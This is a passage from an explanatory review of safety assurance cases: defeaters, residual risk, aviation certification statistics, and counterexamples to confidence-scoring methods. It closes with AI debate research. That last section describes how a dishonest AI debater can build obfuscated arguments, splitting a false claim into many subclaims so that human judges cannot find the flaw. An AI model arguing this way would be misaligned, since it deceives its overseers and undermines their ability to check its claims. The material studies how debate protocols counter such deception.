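| Could a duplicate code from an arriving aircraft last too long? | The plan to detect and resolve it within X seconds | Doubt not eliminated with high confidence |
| Does the system detect duplicates in time? | Software tests, simulations and an analysis of past operations | Not enough confidence |
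| Does somebody resolve them in time? | None yet | Undeveloped |
| Do the simulation models represent the real system? | None yet | Open |
| Do the simulations cover enough operating conditions? | Simulation scripts derived from real operations | Low confidence |

The last point lacks an analysis showing that the scripts cover the known hazardous scenarios. Without that analysis, the engineers' rule allows low confidence at best. This weakens the claim that the system detects duplicates in time, and therefore the answer to the doubt about arriving aircraft.

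If the engineers receive a satisfactory analysis, they will have high confidence that the simulations cover enough conditions. They will still need to show that somebody resolves duplicates in time and to answer the doubt about the simulation models. New evidence could also strengthen the original doubt, for example if field reports showed that the system had missed duplicates.

Assurance 2.0 would treat the example more strictly. It has no "low confidence" status for a challenged claim, so either open doubt about the simulations would leave the detection claim unsupported until the engineers refuted or accepted that doubt.

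Diemert and colleagues are less clear about what acceptance involves. They define a residual defeater as one that people consider acceptable without further argument. But they describe the doubt about the simulation models as both residual and undeveloped, and an undeveloped doubt may be one that nobody has looked at yet. Assurance 2.0 requires a written justification before a doubt can count as an accepted risk, and the example contains no justification for this doubt. Both methods allow some doubts to remain. Diemert and colleagues say that real systems almost always have doubts nobody can resolve, so it would be impractical to require that none remain.

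### Grounds for accepting a risk

Bloomfield and Rushby measure the risk from a doubt as the likelihood of a failure times the harm it would do. Ideally, engineers estimate this risk for the worst case. They can do so for doubts such as how many sensors might fail on one mission, but other doubts are harder to assess.

One example is static analysis, in which a tool checks a program without running it. The tool raises alarms that it cannot confirm or rule out, so people have to decide which are false. They may mistakenly dismiss alarms that point to real bugs. Engineers can collect statistics on how often this happens, but they can hardly know what each missed bug would do.

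The doubts also add up. If the engineers have identified all the remaining doubts about a claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby derive this limit:

P(C is false) ≤ P(missing case) + P(bad evidence) + P(misapplied step)

The first term covers cases that the argument leaves out, such as a third fault in a system built to withstand two. The second covers weaknesses in the evidence, such as wrongly dismissed alarms. The third covers steps in the argument that may not apply to the system. If the three probabilities were 1%, 2% and 1%, the chance that the claim is false would be at most 4%. This limit doesn't account for doubts that nobody has thought of.

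Bloomfield and Rushby sort the remaining risks into three levels:

- **Significant:** the risk is above the threshold for concern by itself. Engineers must eliminate or reduce it.
- **Minor:** the risk is below the threshold, but many such risks together might exceed it. Engineers must keep count, because "10 might be acceptable, but not 100".
- **Negligible:** even many risks of this kind together stay below the threshold. Warnings about programming style might be an example.

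The finished case may contain negligible risks and a manageable number of minor ones. This is slightly more permissive than the authors' shorter guide, which tells engineers to eliminate all but negligible risks.

Counting the risks matters because risks that look harmless individually can add up. If reviewers had wrongly dismissed every alarm, each resulting bug might appear very rarely, but together the bugs could cause failures unacceptably often. Bloomfield and Rushby see a similar problem in self-driving cars, whose vision systems may misread scenes for many reasons that are each rare but together cause failures quite often. A single misread frame may not matter, however, if the system reads the frames before and after it correctly.

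Some doubts cannot be accepted as residual risks. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if engineers suspect that the subclaims in an argument step do not establish the parent claim, they must investigate and eliminate the doubt, because it could have serious consequences. This rule is hard to apply to the human simulator. One engineer could call it a missing case, like the third fault, and try to estimate its likelihood. Another could say it shows that the step from easy questions to hard ones is wrong, in which case engineers could not accept the doubt.

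For now, experts set the threshold and judge which risks fall below it. Bloomfield and Rushby ask only that these experts make a "best-efforts" review and record the results, and hope that historical data and statistical models will help later. People outside the development team then assess the whole case and write a "sentencing statement", in which they judge that the system is adequately safe, that it is unsafe, or that the case is insufficient to decide. They also state that they have actively explored doubts and identified what evidence could prove their judgement wrong.

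To accept the doubt about the air traffic simulations, the experts would have to say how likely the models are to misrepresent the real system and how often this would hide a duplicate that lasts too long. They might cite past operations and the controllers' usual success in resolving duplicates. But the possible harm includes a collision, so they would need good evidence that the likelihood is very low.

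### Why testing is not enough

Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operating life of all aircraft of one type. Together, the aircraft of a modern type could make 100 million to a billion flights. Taking an average flight to be about 90 minutes, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the failure rate must be at most about one per billion hours.

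Nobody can demonstrate this by testing alone. If a system runs for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. They would therefore need to test it for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the tests would take more than a century.

Engineers do know something else, however. The assurance case gives them some confidence, before the aircraft enters service, that the design has no critical faults. Let c be that confidence, expressed as a probability, and let f be the chance that a faulty design suffers a critical failure on any one flight. The chance of a critical failure on a flight is then

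f × (1 − c)

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, early nuclear regulators seem to have assumed that every system was faulty, which makes c zero, and to have relied on tests to show that f was below one in 1,000. If they had accepted a c of 0.9, tests showing that f was below one in 100 would have given the same result at much lower cost. Aircraft regulations instead seem to be based on the assumption that a faulty design is certain to fail, so engineers would need to be 99.9999999% confident that the design has no critical faults. Bloomfield and Rushby call this level of confidence "completely implausible".

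They suggest asking instead how likely the fleet is to complete n flights without a critical failure. The formula is

c + (1 − c) × (1 − f)ⁿ

The first term, c, is the chance that the design has no critical faults and so never has a critical failure. The second is the chance that it has such a fault but still completes n flights without a critical failure. Only the second term shrinks as n grows, so if c is 0.9, the fleet has at least a 90% chance of completing any number of flights without a critical failure.

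If regulators approve ten aircraft types with this level of confidence, which may sound sufficient for a single type, they should expect one of the ten to have a critical fault. They therefore also need a reason to think that a faulty design would survive, and failure-free flights can provide one.

### From test flights to a fleet

Suppose an aircraft type has already made r flights without a critical failure, and engineers want to predict whether it will reach n flights in total. The prediction depends on f, which nobody knows. Strigini and Povyakalo, whose work Bloomfield and Rushby use here, found a way to calculate the worst possible answer, whatever the true value of f. If c is above 0.9, the chance of success is well above the minimum set by c, provided that

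r > n/10

In other words, the aircraft must already have made more than a tenth of the flights in the prediction.

The gain is easy to work out at the boundary, where c is exactly 0.9 and r is exactly n/10. The chance of completing all n flights, given that the first r went well, is

[c + (1 − c)(1 − f)ⁿ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − f)ʳ]

The chance of success is smallest when f describes a design with a well-hidden fault, which has about a 77% chance of getting through the first tenth of its flights but only a 7% chance of getting through them all. Completing the first tenth without a critical failure therefore reduces the fleet's worst-case chance of one from 10% to about 7%. Engineers with more prior confidence would start below 10%.

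Flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000 flights. By the condition above, these support a prediction of up to about 10,000 flights in total, far fewer than an aircraft type makes over its whole life. The Airbus A320 series, for example, had made more than 150 million flights by 2019.

Regulators can start with a shorter prediction because a new type enters service gradually. At first they need confidence only in, for example, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a critical failure, the new flights count towards r, and the regulators can predict the next six months, when the fleet will be larger. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "bootstrapping". If each period multiplied the total number of flights by ten, five periods would take an aircraft type from 1,000 flights to 100 million.

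Dividing the future into short periods makes the aircraft safer only because people can look at what has happened and ground or repair the aircraft before many more of them are flying. If nobody ever grounded or repaired the aircraft, the fleet would have the same chance of completing 100 million flights whether regulators predicted them all at once or in five stages.

The figure for c also needs support. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that general methods of calculating confidence may have difficulty reaching 0.9, and they expect people to judge the case as a whole instead. They also ignore accepted risks when they assess whether a design is free of faults, even though those risks could reveal one. If the experts have underestimated the risks, c is too high and so are the predictions that depend on it.

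### What aviation relies on

Gradual exposure would achieve little if airlines hid their problems. Bloomfield and Rushby say commercial aviation has a legal and ethical framework in which people report all incidents promptly and investigate them dispassionately. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then order airlines to correct a fault or work around it. In extreme cases it grounds the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 787 in January 2013 because of battery problems.

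A statistical model by Bishop suggests that this process makes aircraft significantly safer in the long run. Under assumptions that Bloomfield and Rushby call plausible, this holds even if the fleet keeps flying after someone discovers a fault, and even if the repairs are imperfect.

An aircraft should survive the first appearance of a fault so that people can learn from it. The FAA therefore requires that no single fault be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Redundant equipment helps. Control systems also read their sensors and adjust the aircraft many times a second, so they can often correct a brief error within the next few cycles. These measures would not help with a system whose first serious failure was irreversible.

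Operating experience can mislead, as it did with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, and the official review found that its safety case had rested on an assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. Diemert and colleagues cite this as an example of confirmation bias. In the statistical account, failure-free flights add to the confidence engineers already have from examining the design, but the people responsible for the Nimrod used its record as a reason not to examine the design properly.

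The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are a more direct challenge, because the aircraft had passed certification despite the design faults that caused them, which were in MCAS, part of its flight-control system. In a footnote, Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Boeing followed neither the spirit nor the letter of established safety requirements, and that FAA oversight was weak and "possibly captured", meaning the regulator may have served the company's interests. They conclude that the crashes do not refute their methods but show that the methods cannot work without a genuine safety culture.

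This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but before the crashes a reviewer might well have assumed that Boeing and the FAA had a genuine safety culture. An assurance case that relies on the statistical account should therefore include a defeater saying that the company may be hiding problems or the regulator may be failing to look for them. The engineers would need evidence against it, as they would for any other defeater.

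Bloomfield and Rushby present their account as an explanation of why past certification has worked, but they do not claim that regulators reasoned this way at the time. A system can also have a good safety record even if some of the accepted risks were larger than the experts thought.

### Criticism of Assurance 2.0

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) propose a method that takes much from Assurance 2.0, but they say that people should keep refining an argument rather than accept it with any remaining uncertainties.

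Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. Its developers want to show that it finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person. In tests, the tool does as well as experts looking at the same photographs, but nobody knows whether the experts would find more cracks in person. Hafver and colleagues therefore mark the main claim as uncertain.

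They allow engineers to assume something only if the engineers have a reliable way to make it true, or to notice when it stops being true and respond, or if they can reasonably require someone else to control it. In the crack example, the developers assume that the photographs cover at least the areas an expert would inspect, because they can check this.

Under this condition, engineers of the system that withstands two faults could not dismiss a third merely because it is unlikely. They would need a way to prevent it, or to detect it and respond. Alternatively, they could change the claim to one about the probability of failure and give strong evidence for the figure. Bloomfield and Rushby had already defended a more permissive rule, arguing that the world is uncertain and nobody can resolve every potential defeater.

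Hafver and colleagues also object to the way Assurance 2.0 treats side-claims. They propose that if the side-claim is true, the parent claim should take whatever status the subclaims give it, including false. If the side-claim is false or uncertain, the parent claim should be uncertain. A broken switch could then make "the light is OK" false, which Assurance 2.0 allows only through an exact defeater. But the rule works only if the side-claim says that the subclaims are necessary as well as sufficient. Otherwise, the rule would classify a driver as unsafe because somebody once ran into him. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases.

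Earlier critics objected to the demand that every step of an argument be deductive, meaning that the subclaims guarantee the parent claim. They coined the name "natural language deductivism" as an insult, because they thought the approach misrepresented how people argue in ordinary life. Bloomfield and Rushby, who say they have adopted the name "with pride", answer that they are concerned with assurance cases, not everyday arguments, and that a gap in an assurance case may hide a danger. In their original manifesto, they did allow weaker steps where absolutely necessary.

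Graydon raises a more practical worry that people may misunderstand a case written for a purpose different from their own. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they are "not so pessimistic". They hope that standard forms of argument, and tools for exploring and challenging a case, will help reviewers reach a common understanding. Confirming this would take a study of reviewers.

### Objections written by language models

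Engineers have usually had to think of defeaters themselves, which takes time and experience, but a language model can produce them in seconds. *CoDefeater* (2024), an early exploratory study, asked GPT-3.5 to act as an expert safety analyst and find every defeater for each claim it was given. One of the study's two assurance cases concerned the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from its own beams. People had already recorded 103 defeaters in that case.

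A group at the University of Toronto has since studied how useful such objections are. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reports two evaluations. In one, three reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that a model had generated. In the other, eight practitioners used the method while working on assurance cases. The main results were:

- Practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases.
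- About 52% of the generated defeaters gave concrete information about what was wrong, where it was and why it mattered.
- Only about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent.
- In the practitioner study, about 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% came only from the model.

The other 68% may still have included good objections, since a practitioner might leave out one that the case already answers. The last pair suggests that people and models notice different things. Practitioners found the method especially useful as a check after their own first attempt.

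Viger contrasts useful objections, or defeaters, with useless ones. For a car's adaptive cruise control, a reviewer could usefully object that the case does not consider incorrect sensor readings, and name the claim this affects. Objecting that the case may have overlooked something somewhere is useless because, although this is almost certainly true of any large system, it gives the engineers nothing to investigate.

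Viger argues that a model's mistakes are relatively safe in this role because they create false doubt instead of false confidence. Engineers review the objections as questions rather than conclusions. But false doubts still take time to investigate. In Assurance 2.0, a single uninvestigated defeater makes a claim unsupported, so a model that produced hundreds could keep a case open for months. Tired engineers might be tempted to accept the remaining defeaters in bulk as residual risks. They might also trust a case too much because the model had found nothing serious in it.

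Sorting the objections is difficult even for experts. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, 2026) reanalysed the Toronto data, which they count as 172 defeaters, 75 for the cruise control and 97 for the CERN system. Two reviewers had scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater as missing or unacceptable, generic, or specific and reasonable. One defeater said that the CERN case relied on a single system to detect dangerous beam loss. Its "what" and "where" scored well, but its "why" was rated generic.

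Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The highest value was 0.442. When scoring the explanations of why the cruise control defeaters mattered, the reviewers gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. They would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance, so kappa was slightly below zero. But each reviewer gave only one of these explanations the lowest score, and most of their disagreements were about whether an explanation was generic or specific rather than whether it was any good.

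To make the scoring more consistent, Rohlinger and colleagues trained software mainly on defeaters the reviewers had agreed on. Its average F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.84 out of 1. It did less well on the disputed defeaters. In the cruise control data, it gave the top score to 40 of the 42 disputed explanations, while the two reviewers had given it to 27 and 22. Because the software approved nearly all of them, it would not reduce engineers' reading by much.

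Even a good list of objections may miss dangers in the system itself. In a 2025 NASA report, Graydon and Lehman observe that people have begun to use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions as well as for flaws in an argument. Rohlinger and colleagues, who cite the report, take this to suggest that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that a defeater is more properly a hazard if it requires a change to the system.

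A language model would help a breaker in ARC's game more than it would help a safety engineer. If the model suggested 100 counterexamples and 99 were nonsense, the breaker could stop at the one that worked, because one working counterexample is enough to reject the proposal. The safety engineer would have to give a reason for setting aside each of the other 99.

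## Counterexamples to methods of scoring confidence

Engineers who must decide whether a long assurance case is good enough want to know how much confidence it justifies, and many researchers have proposed ways to calculate this. Two researchers at NASA tested such proposals much as a breaker would, by constructing cases in which the calculation gives an implausible answer. They did not estimate how often such cases occur.

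### Counting the doubts removed

One of the simplest scores comes from eliminative argumentation. Goodenough and colleagues write it as i|n, read as "i out of n", where n is the number of defeaters that engineers have identified and i is the number they have eliminated. If the engineers replace a general doubt with more specific ones, only the specific ones count. The keypad example, with four of its six specific doubts eliminated, scores 4|6. The score is not a fraction, so 4|6 does not reduce to 2|3, and it does not give the probability that the claim is true.

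Suppose a team claims that some software meets a safety requirement, and cites a test report as evidence. The team lists ten doubts. Nine of them, one for each section of the report, are that a random memory error corrupted the section while somebody was typing it. The tenth is that the testers ran the wrong version of the software. The team checks all nine sections and finds no errors, but doesn't check the version. Its score is 9|10, even though the report may describe different software. A second team with the same list confirms the version and checks eight of the sections. Its score is also 9|10, though its only remaining doubt, a memory error in the ninth section, is almost absurd.

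In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) uses these two kinds of doubt to show that defeaters are not equally important. He also points out that honest analysts can score the same gap differently. In one of Goodenough and colleagues' own examples, a single doubt about incomplete testing remains, but the score is either 1|2 or 3|4, depending on whether the analyst counts paths through the program or blocks of code.

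Goodenough and colleagues knew about both problems. They warn against comparing scores directly and say that the remaining doubts matter more than the total. They also argue that developers would not pad a case with trivial doubts to raise its score, so there is no need to weight doubts by importance. Graydon replies that analysts may divide up the same doubts differently without meaning to deceive anyone. Counting only the remaining doubts does not help with the two software teams either, because each has one left, so a reviewer has to read the doubts themselves.

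The notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who avoided this problem by putting tests in order. The test most likely to expose a false hypothesis comes first, and each later test repeats the earlier ones while varying something new. A hypothesis that bees recognise colours, for example, has to hold when the shape and smell of their food source change. The score is the number of the last test passed, so a hypothesis that fails the first test scores zero. If the doubt about the software version came first on the list, the first team would score 0|10. The second team would still score 9|10 if its remaining doubt came last.

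Cohen's scores only rank hypotheses, and they can compare only those that face the same list of tests. Goodenough and colleagues dropped the ordering. Graydon recommends giving their score a different name from Cohen's and telling readers that nobody has yet shown it to be valid.

### Twelve techniques and nine counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve other techniques, described in fifteen papers, and found counterexamples to nine of them. Five of the twelve use Bayes nets, six use theories that distinguish disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it, and one uses weighted averages.

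They began by reproducing each technique's original published example. They then changed some of the details, keeping the formulas, weights and other inputs as close to the original as they could. This made it harder to object that they had misapplied the technique.

The other three techniques did not undergo the test that the nine failed, because two of the papers gave no worked example to reproduce and the example in the third was a poor basis for a plausible variant.

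One counterexample concerns a technique by Ayoub, Chang and colleagues. An analyst rates how sufficient each piece of evidence is, how insufficient it is, and how uncertain the analyst is, with the three ratings adding up to 1. The analyst rates the claim that engineers have dealt with all the hazards by averaging the ratings for the individual hazards.

The published example has two hazards, and Graydon and Holloway extended it to 21. Formal proofs show that the design eliminates hazards 1 to 20, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.8. For hazard 21, a fault analysis and some tests together have a sufficiency of 0.815. The overall sufficiency is

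(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.801

Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the software that checked the proof for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what the engineers think it shows. Graydon and Holloway lower its sufficiency to 0.05, which gives

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

In another variant, all the proofs are sound but operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the permitted limit.

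| Variant | Overall sufficiency | Overall uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence is sound | 0.801 | 0.099 |
| The proof for hazard 20 is worthless | 0.765 | 0.096 |
| Records show hazard 21 occurring too often | 0.777 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues set no exact threshold, but they rejected one argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its sufficiency. All three variants pass that test. An analyst who relied on the result could approve a system with a hazard that the engineers know they have not controlled.

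Another counterexample concerns a Bayes net by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. Analysts are 90% confident that engineers have eliminated two hazards and 85% confident that the search for hazards was complete, and the net gives 89.460% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the 85%. Raising it to 99.9% gave 89.996%, and lowering it to 0.1% gave 86.404%. The net therefore gives 86% confidence that the system is safe even when analysts are almost certain that the engineers missed hazards.

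The cause is a table of probabilities inside the net, which makes the premises at least 80% likely to be adequate whatever the state of the hazard search. Zhao and colleagues called this table "very arbitrary" and said that experts should discuss it in practice, so a defender could blame the table instead of the technique. But they offered no better table, and Graydon and Holloway kept the original to avoid being accused of choosing implausible numbers.

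Some of the other counterexamples need little arithmetic. In one technique, the assessor records whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled a list of hazards. The answer is yes even if the information shows that they are incompetent, so the list can still earn a very high rating. Another technique records how often failures happen separately from how severe they are. It therefore gives the same result for a system whose most severe failure has a frequency of 10⁻⁹ and one whose most severe failure has a frequency of 10⁻³, provided both systems have the same overall list of frequencies and the same overall list of severities.

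A technique by Cyra and Górski errs in the other direction. Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with 20 hazards, where analysts had at least high confidence that engineers had dealt with each one. The technique gave very low confidence that the system was safe, the same rating as for a system with almost no evidence about one of its hazards. This result is easier to defend, because if 20 independent claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 36%.

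### What the study concluded

Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on any of these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy until there is strong, direct evidence that its results are trustworthy. They think the people who propose a technique must supply that evidence. They do not say that the underlying theories of probability are wrong.

They found only two attempts to do so. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to assess simple arguments. On a verbal scale of confidence, the technique's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own answers differed when they repeated an assessment. This is encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same data to tune the technique. The other attempt surveyed the opinions of 21 safety experts and did not measure accuracy. Thirteen agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate,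 and the rest were neutral.

Graydon and Holloway suggest several tests that researchers could run instead. Different people who apply a technique to the same argument should get similar results, and so should people who write different but acceptable arguments for the same system. Agreement alone would not be enough, since a technique that always reported medium confidence would pass both tests. Researchers could also check whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents, though accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

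### Replies to the counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway accept that a technique may be accurate in general and fail only in odd cases, but say that showing this would take studies of typical analysts assessing typical arguments. A second possible defence of these techniques is that engineers need some way to measure confidence and have nothing better. Graydon and Holloway answer that an untested number may be riskier than an untested verbal judgement, because readers tend to trust the number's apparent precision.

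Bloomfield and Rushby see dangers in expressing confidence in either words or numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on figures that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

Their main answer to the counterexamples is to calculate confidence only after reviewers have looked for defeaters and checked that every claim in the argument is true. If the proof were worthless, the claim about hazard 20 would not count as true, so the assessment would stop before anyone calculated an average.

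Bloomfield and Rushby then choose a formula to suit each step of the argument, such as dividing a claim into separate parts or supporting the same claim in different ways. They multiply the formula's result by the confidence in the side-claim. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete. If the formula gives 90% and confidence in the list is 85%, confidence in the system's safety is 90% × 85% = 76.5%. With 99.9% confidence in the list it is 89.9%, and with 0.1% it would be 0.09%, although reviewers would already have rejected such a case.

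These figures are much more sensible. But Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, so the protection comes mainly from the earlier checks. If engineers accepted the doubt about the proof as a residual risk, the calculation could still go ahead. They do say reviewers should examine the confidence in each claim and not only the final figure.

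They are less convincing about how engineers divide up a case. Graydon and Holloway found three techniques whose results depended on that division. In one, merging nine well-controlled hazards into one lowered the score from 1.85 to 1.25, on a scale where 2 means "strongly satisfied", although the system and the evidence had not changed.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of the problem in which two subclaims, at 95% and 50% confidence, average 72.5%. If ten smaller claims at 95% replace the first one, the average rises to 90.9%. They call this contrived because engineers would have less confidence in each tenth of a test campaign than in the whole campaign. That may be true of test evidence but not of hazards. A design that eliminates a hazard also eliminates every part of it, so confidence that each part is eliminated should be at least as high as confidence that the whole is. Weights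 would solve the problem better, because the average stays at 72.5% if the ten smaller claims share the weight of the claim they replace.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that none of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples apply to their method. They also overstate the study's findings by saying that every technique it examined could give implausible results. ARC would recognise avoiding known counterexamples as a kind of success, but it is not the direct evidence of accuracy that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Hafver and colleagues' method also lacks such evidence. It avoids averaging by using three statuses instead of a number.

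### Reviewing a method and reviewing a system

Safety engineers may seem to apply a double standard. They can accept a system that might suffer a third fault because that fault is unlikely, but Graydon and Holloway did not estimate how likely it is that one of 20 proofs is worthless.

A possible explanation is that they were reviewing methods. An analyst might apply a scoring technique to any system, so nobody can rule out a bad case by pointing to where the technique will be used. Engineers reviewing one air traffic control system know its airspace, procedures and past traffic, so they can argue that some failures are not credible there.

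This is why assurance researchers construct cases when they review a method, but they treat those cases more leniently than ARC does. A builder in ARC's game cannot save a strategy by showing that it usually works. For Graydon and Holloway, a counterexample shows that a technique cannot be trusted in every case, and its defenders then need better evidence that it is useful. They could still recommend an imperfect technique if studies showed that it was accurate often enough. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their own earlier rules, which multiplied confidences or added up doubts, for general use, partly because of counterexamples like the one with 20 hazards. But they think an unusually low result from these rules can show where to investigate.

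This may be partly because researchers could measure, with difficulty, how often a scoring technique misleads people, but not how often an ELK strategy does, since nobody can check the answers that matter most.

A broader claim is also easier to refute with a counterexample, whether it is about a method or a system. "No two aircraft ever share a code" is a claim about a system, and a single counterexample would refute it, but would not refute the narrower claim that Diemert and colleagues used. A builder could likewise claim only that a strategy works for predictors of a certain kind. Some of ARC's counterexamples would then no longer apply, but the builder would have given up ARC's goal of a strategy that works for every possible predictor.

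ELK strategies therefore fit the explanation well while they remain general proposals. Once a developer has used one to train a particular reporter, a reviewer can ask which counterexamples are credible for that reporter's predictor. For example, the complexity penalty may fail if the predictor represents the world as atoms. Engineers could answer that objection well if they could show that their predictor represents solid objects, much as people do. But to show this they would have to understand how the predictor describes the world, and ELK is difficult largely because people may be unable to do that.

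## Debate: a counterexample carried into a safety case

Researchers have carried one counterexample from alignment theory into a sketch of a safety case. It concerns debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program while another AI reviews it. The reviewer objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI cites the documentation of a software library, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of that library. The judge then only has to check the version, which is much easier than understanding the whole change.

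A debate of this kind follows one path through a tree of possible arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the full tree may be far too large to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited time could still use debate to settle very large problems, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

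### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people served as both debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found ways to deal with evasive answers and ambiguous language, but they found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate.

Suppose N is the product of two secret prime numbers, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that N is not prime without revealing its factors, and finding them would take far too much computation. To argue that N is prime, the dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 1,024 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Only the smaller of the two primes lies below the square root, so exactly one of these claims is false. If the factor is equally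 likely to be in any range, each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true.

The honest debater knows that the argument is wrong but can only guess where. Even if they pick the right range, the dishonest debater divides it again, and so on until the claim is about a single number that the judge can check.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. But they also give a recipe that works for any false claim F. The debater picks a claim A that is 50% likely to be true and argues:

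1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. In formal logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so exactly one of the two claims is false: claim 2 if A is true, and claim 1 if it isn't. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true cannot say which. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each claim again in a similar way. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false. The chance that all of them are true is therefore zero, whereas it would be about 37% if the claims were independent.

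An honest debater may also need an argument with 1,024 steps, and a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake in it somewhere. If the judge checks one step, the probability of finding it sound is 1 if the argument is honest and 1,023/1,024 if it is obfuscated. Good's measure, the logarithm of the ratio between the two, is about 0.0004, so a sound step gives the judge almost no evidence. The judge would have to find 922 of the 1,024 steps sound before that result was ten times as likely for an honest argument as for an obfuscated one. As Barnes and Christiano point out, a judge who can make that many checks could ask both debaters for their complete arguments and check those.

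As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, though they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The honest arguments looked much the same. In two of the honest arguments, the debaters had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if a random search would probably expose a mistake, either because the argument is small enough or because it would take many mistakes to make it wrong.

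### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid the problem is to stop following a single path. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, so the program's author would have to document every part of it in advance.

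The 2025 protocol keeps the single path but changes the opponent's task. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and argues for it. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities and never has to find a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states how likely he thinks "yes" is. A computer draws yes or no at random using Bob's probability, and Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
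2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. The computer draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the original claim true. Bob and Alice then settle a bet on his earlier probability.
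5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they return to step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a person judges the claim, and this judgement settles the bet.

Alice's winnings from each bet, which are Bob's losses, are

stake × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The result is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

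Suppose Alice uses the logical recipe to defend a false claim with four subclaims, one of them false. Bob says that her main claim has no chance of being true, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each has a 75% chance of being true. These answers are consistent. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 75% is too low. Three times out of four the subclaim is true and she wins 0.25 of the stake, and once in four it is false and she loses 0.75, so on average she wins nothing. She also averages zero if she bets that 75% is too high, so Bob has countered the argument without knowing where the flaw is.

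### What the theorem covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about these payments. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable (a condition on how small errors add up), an honest Alice earns at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

on average, whatever Bob does. Here d is the number of times the debate goes down a level and ρ measures how unstable the argument is. The other result limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy she adopts, there is a Bob who keeps her average winnings to at most

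(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. An Alice who is right 80% of the time can therefore earn little more than 80% of what honesty would guarantee her. From these results, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive that if training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as he can to Alice's strategy, Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly.

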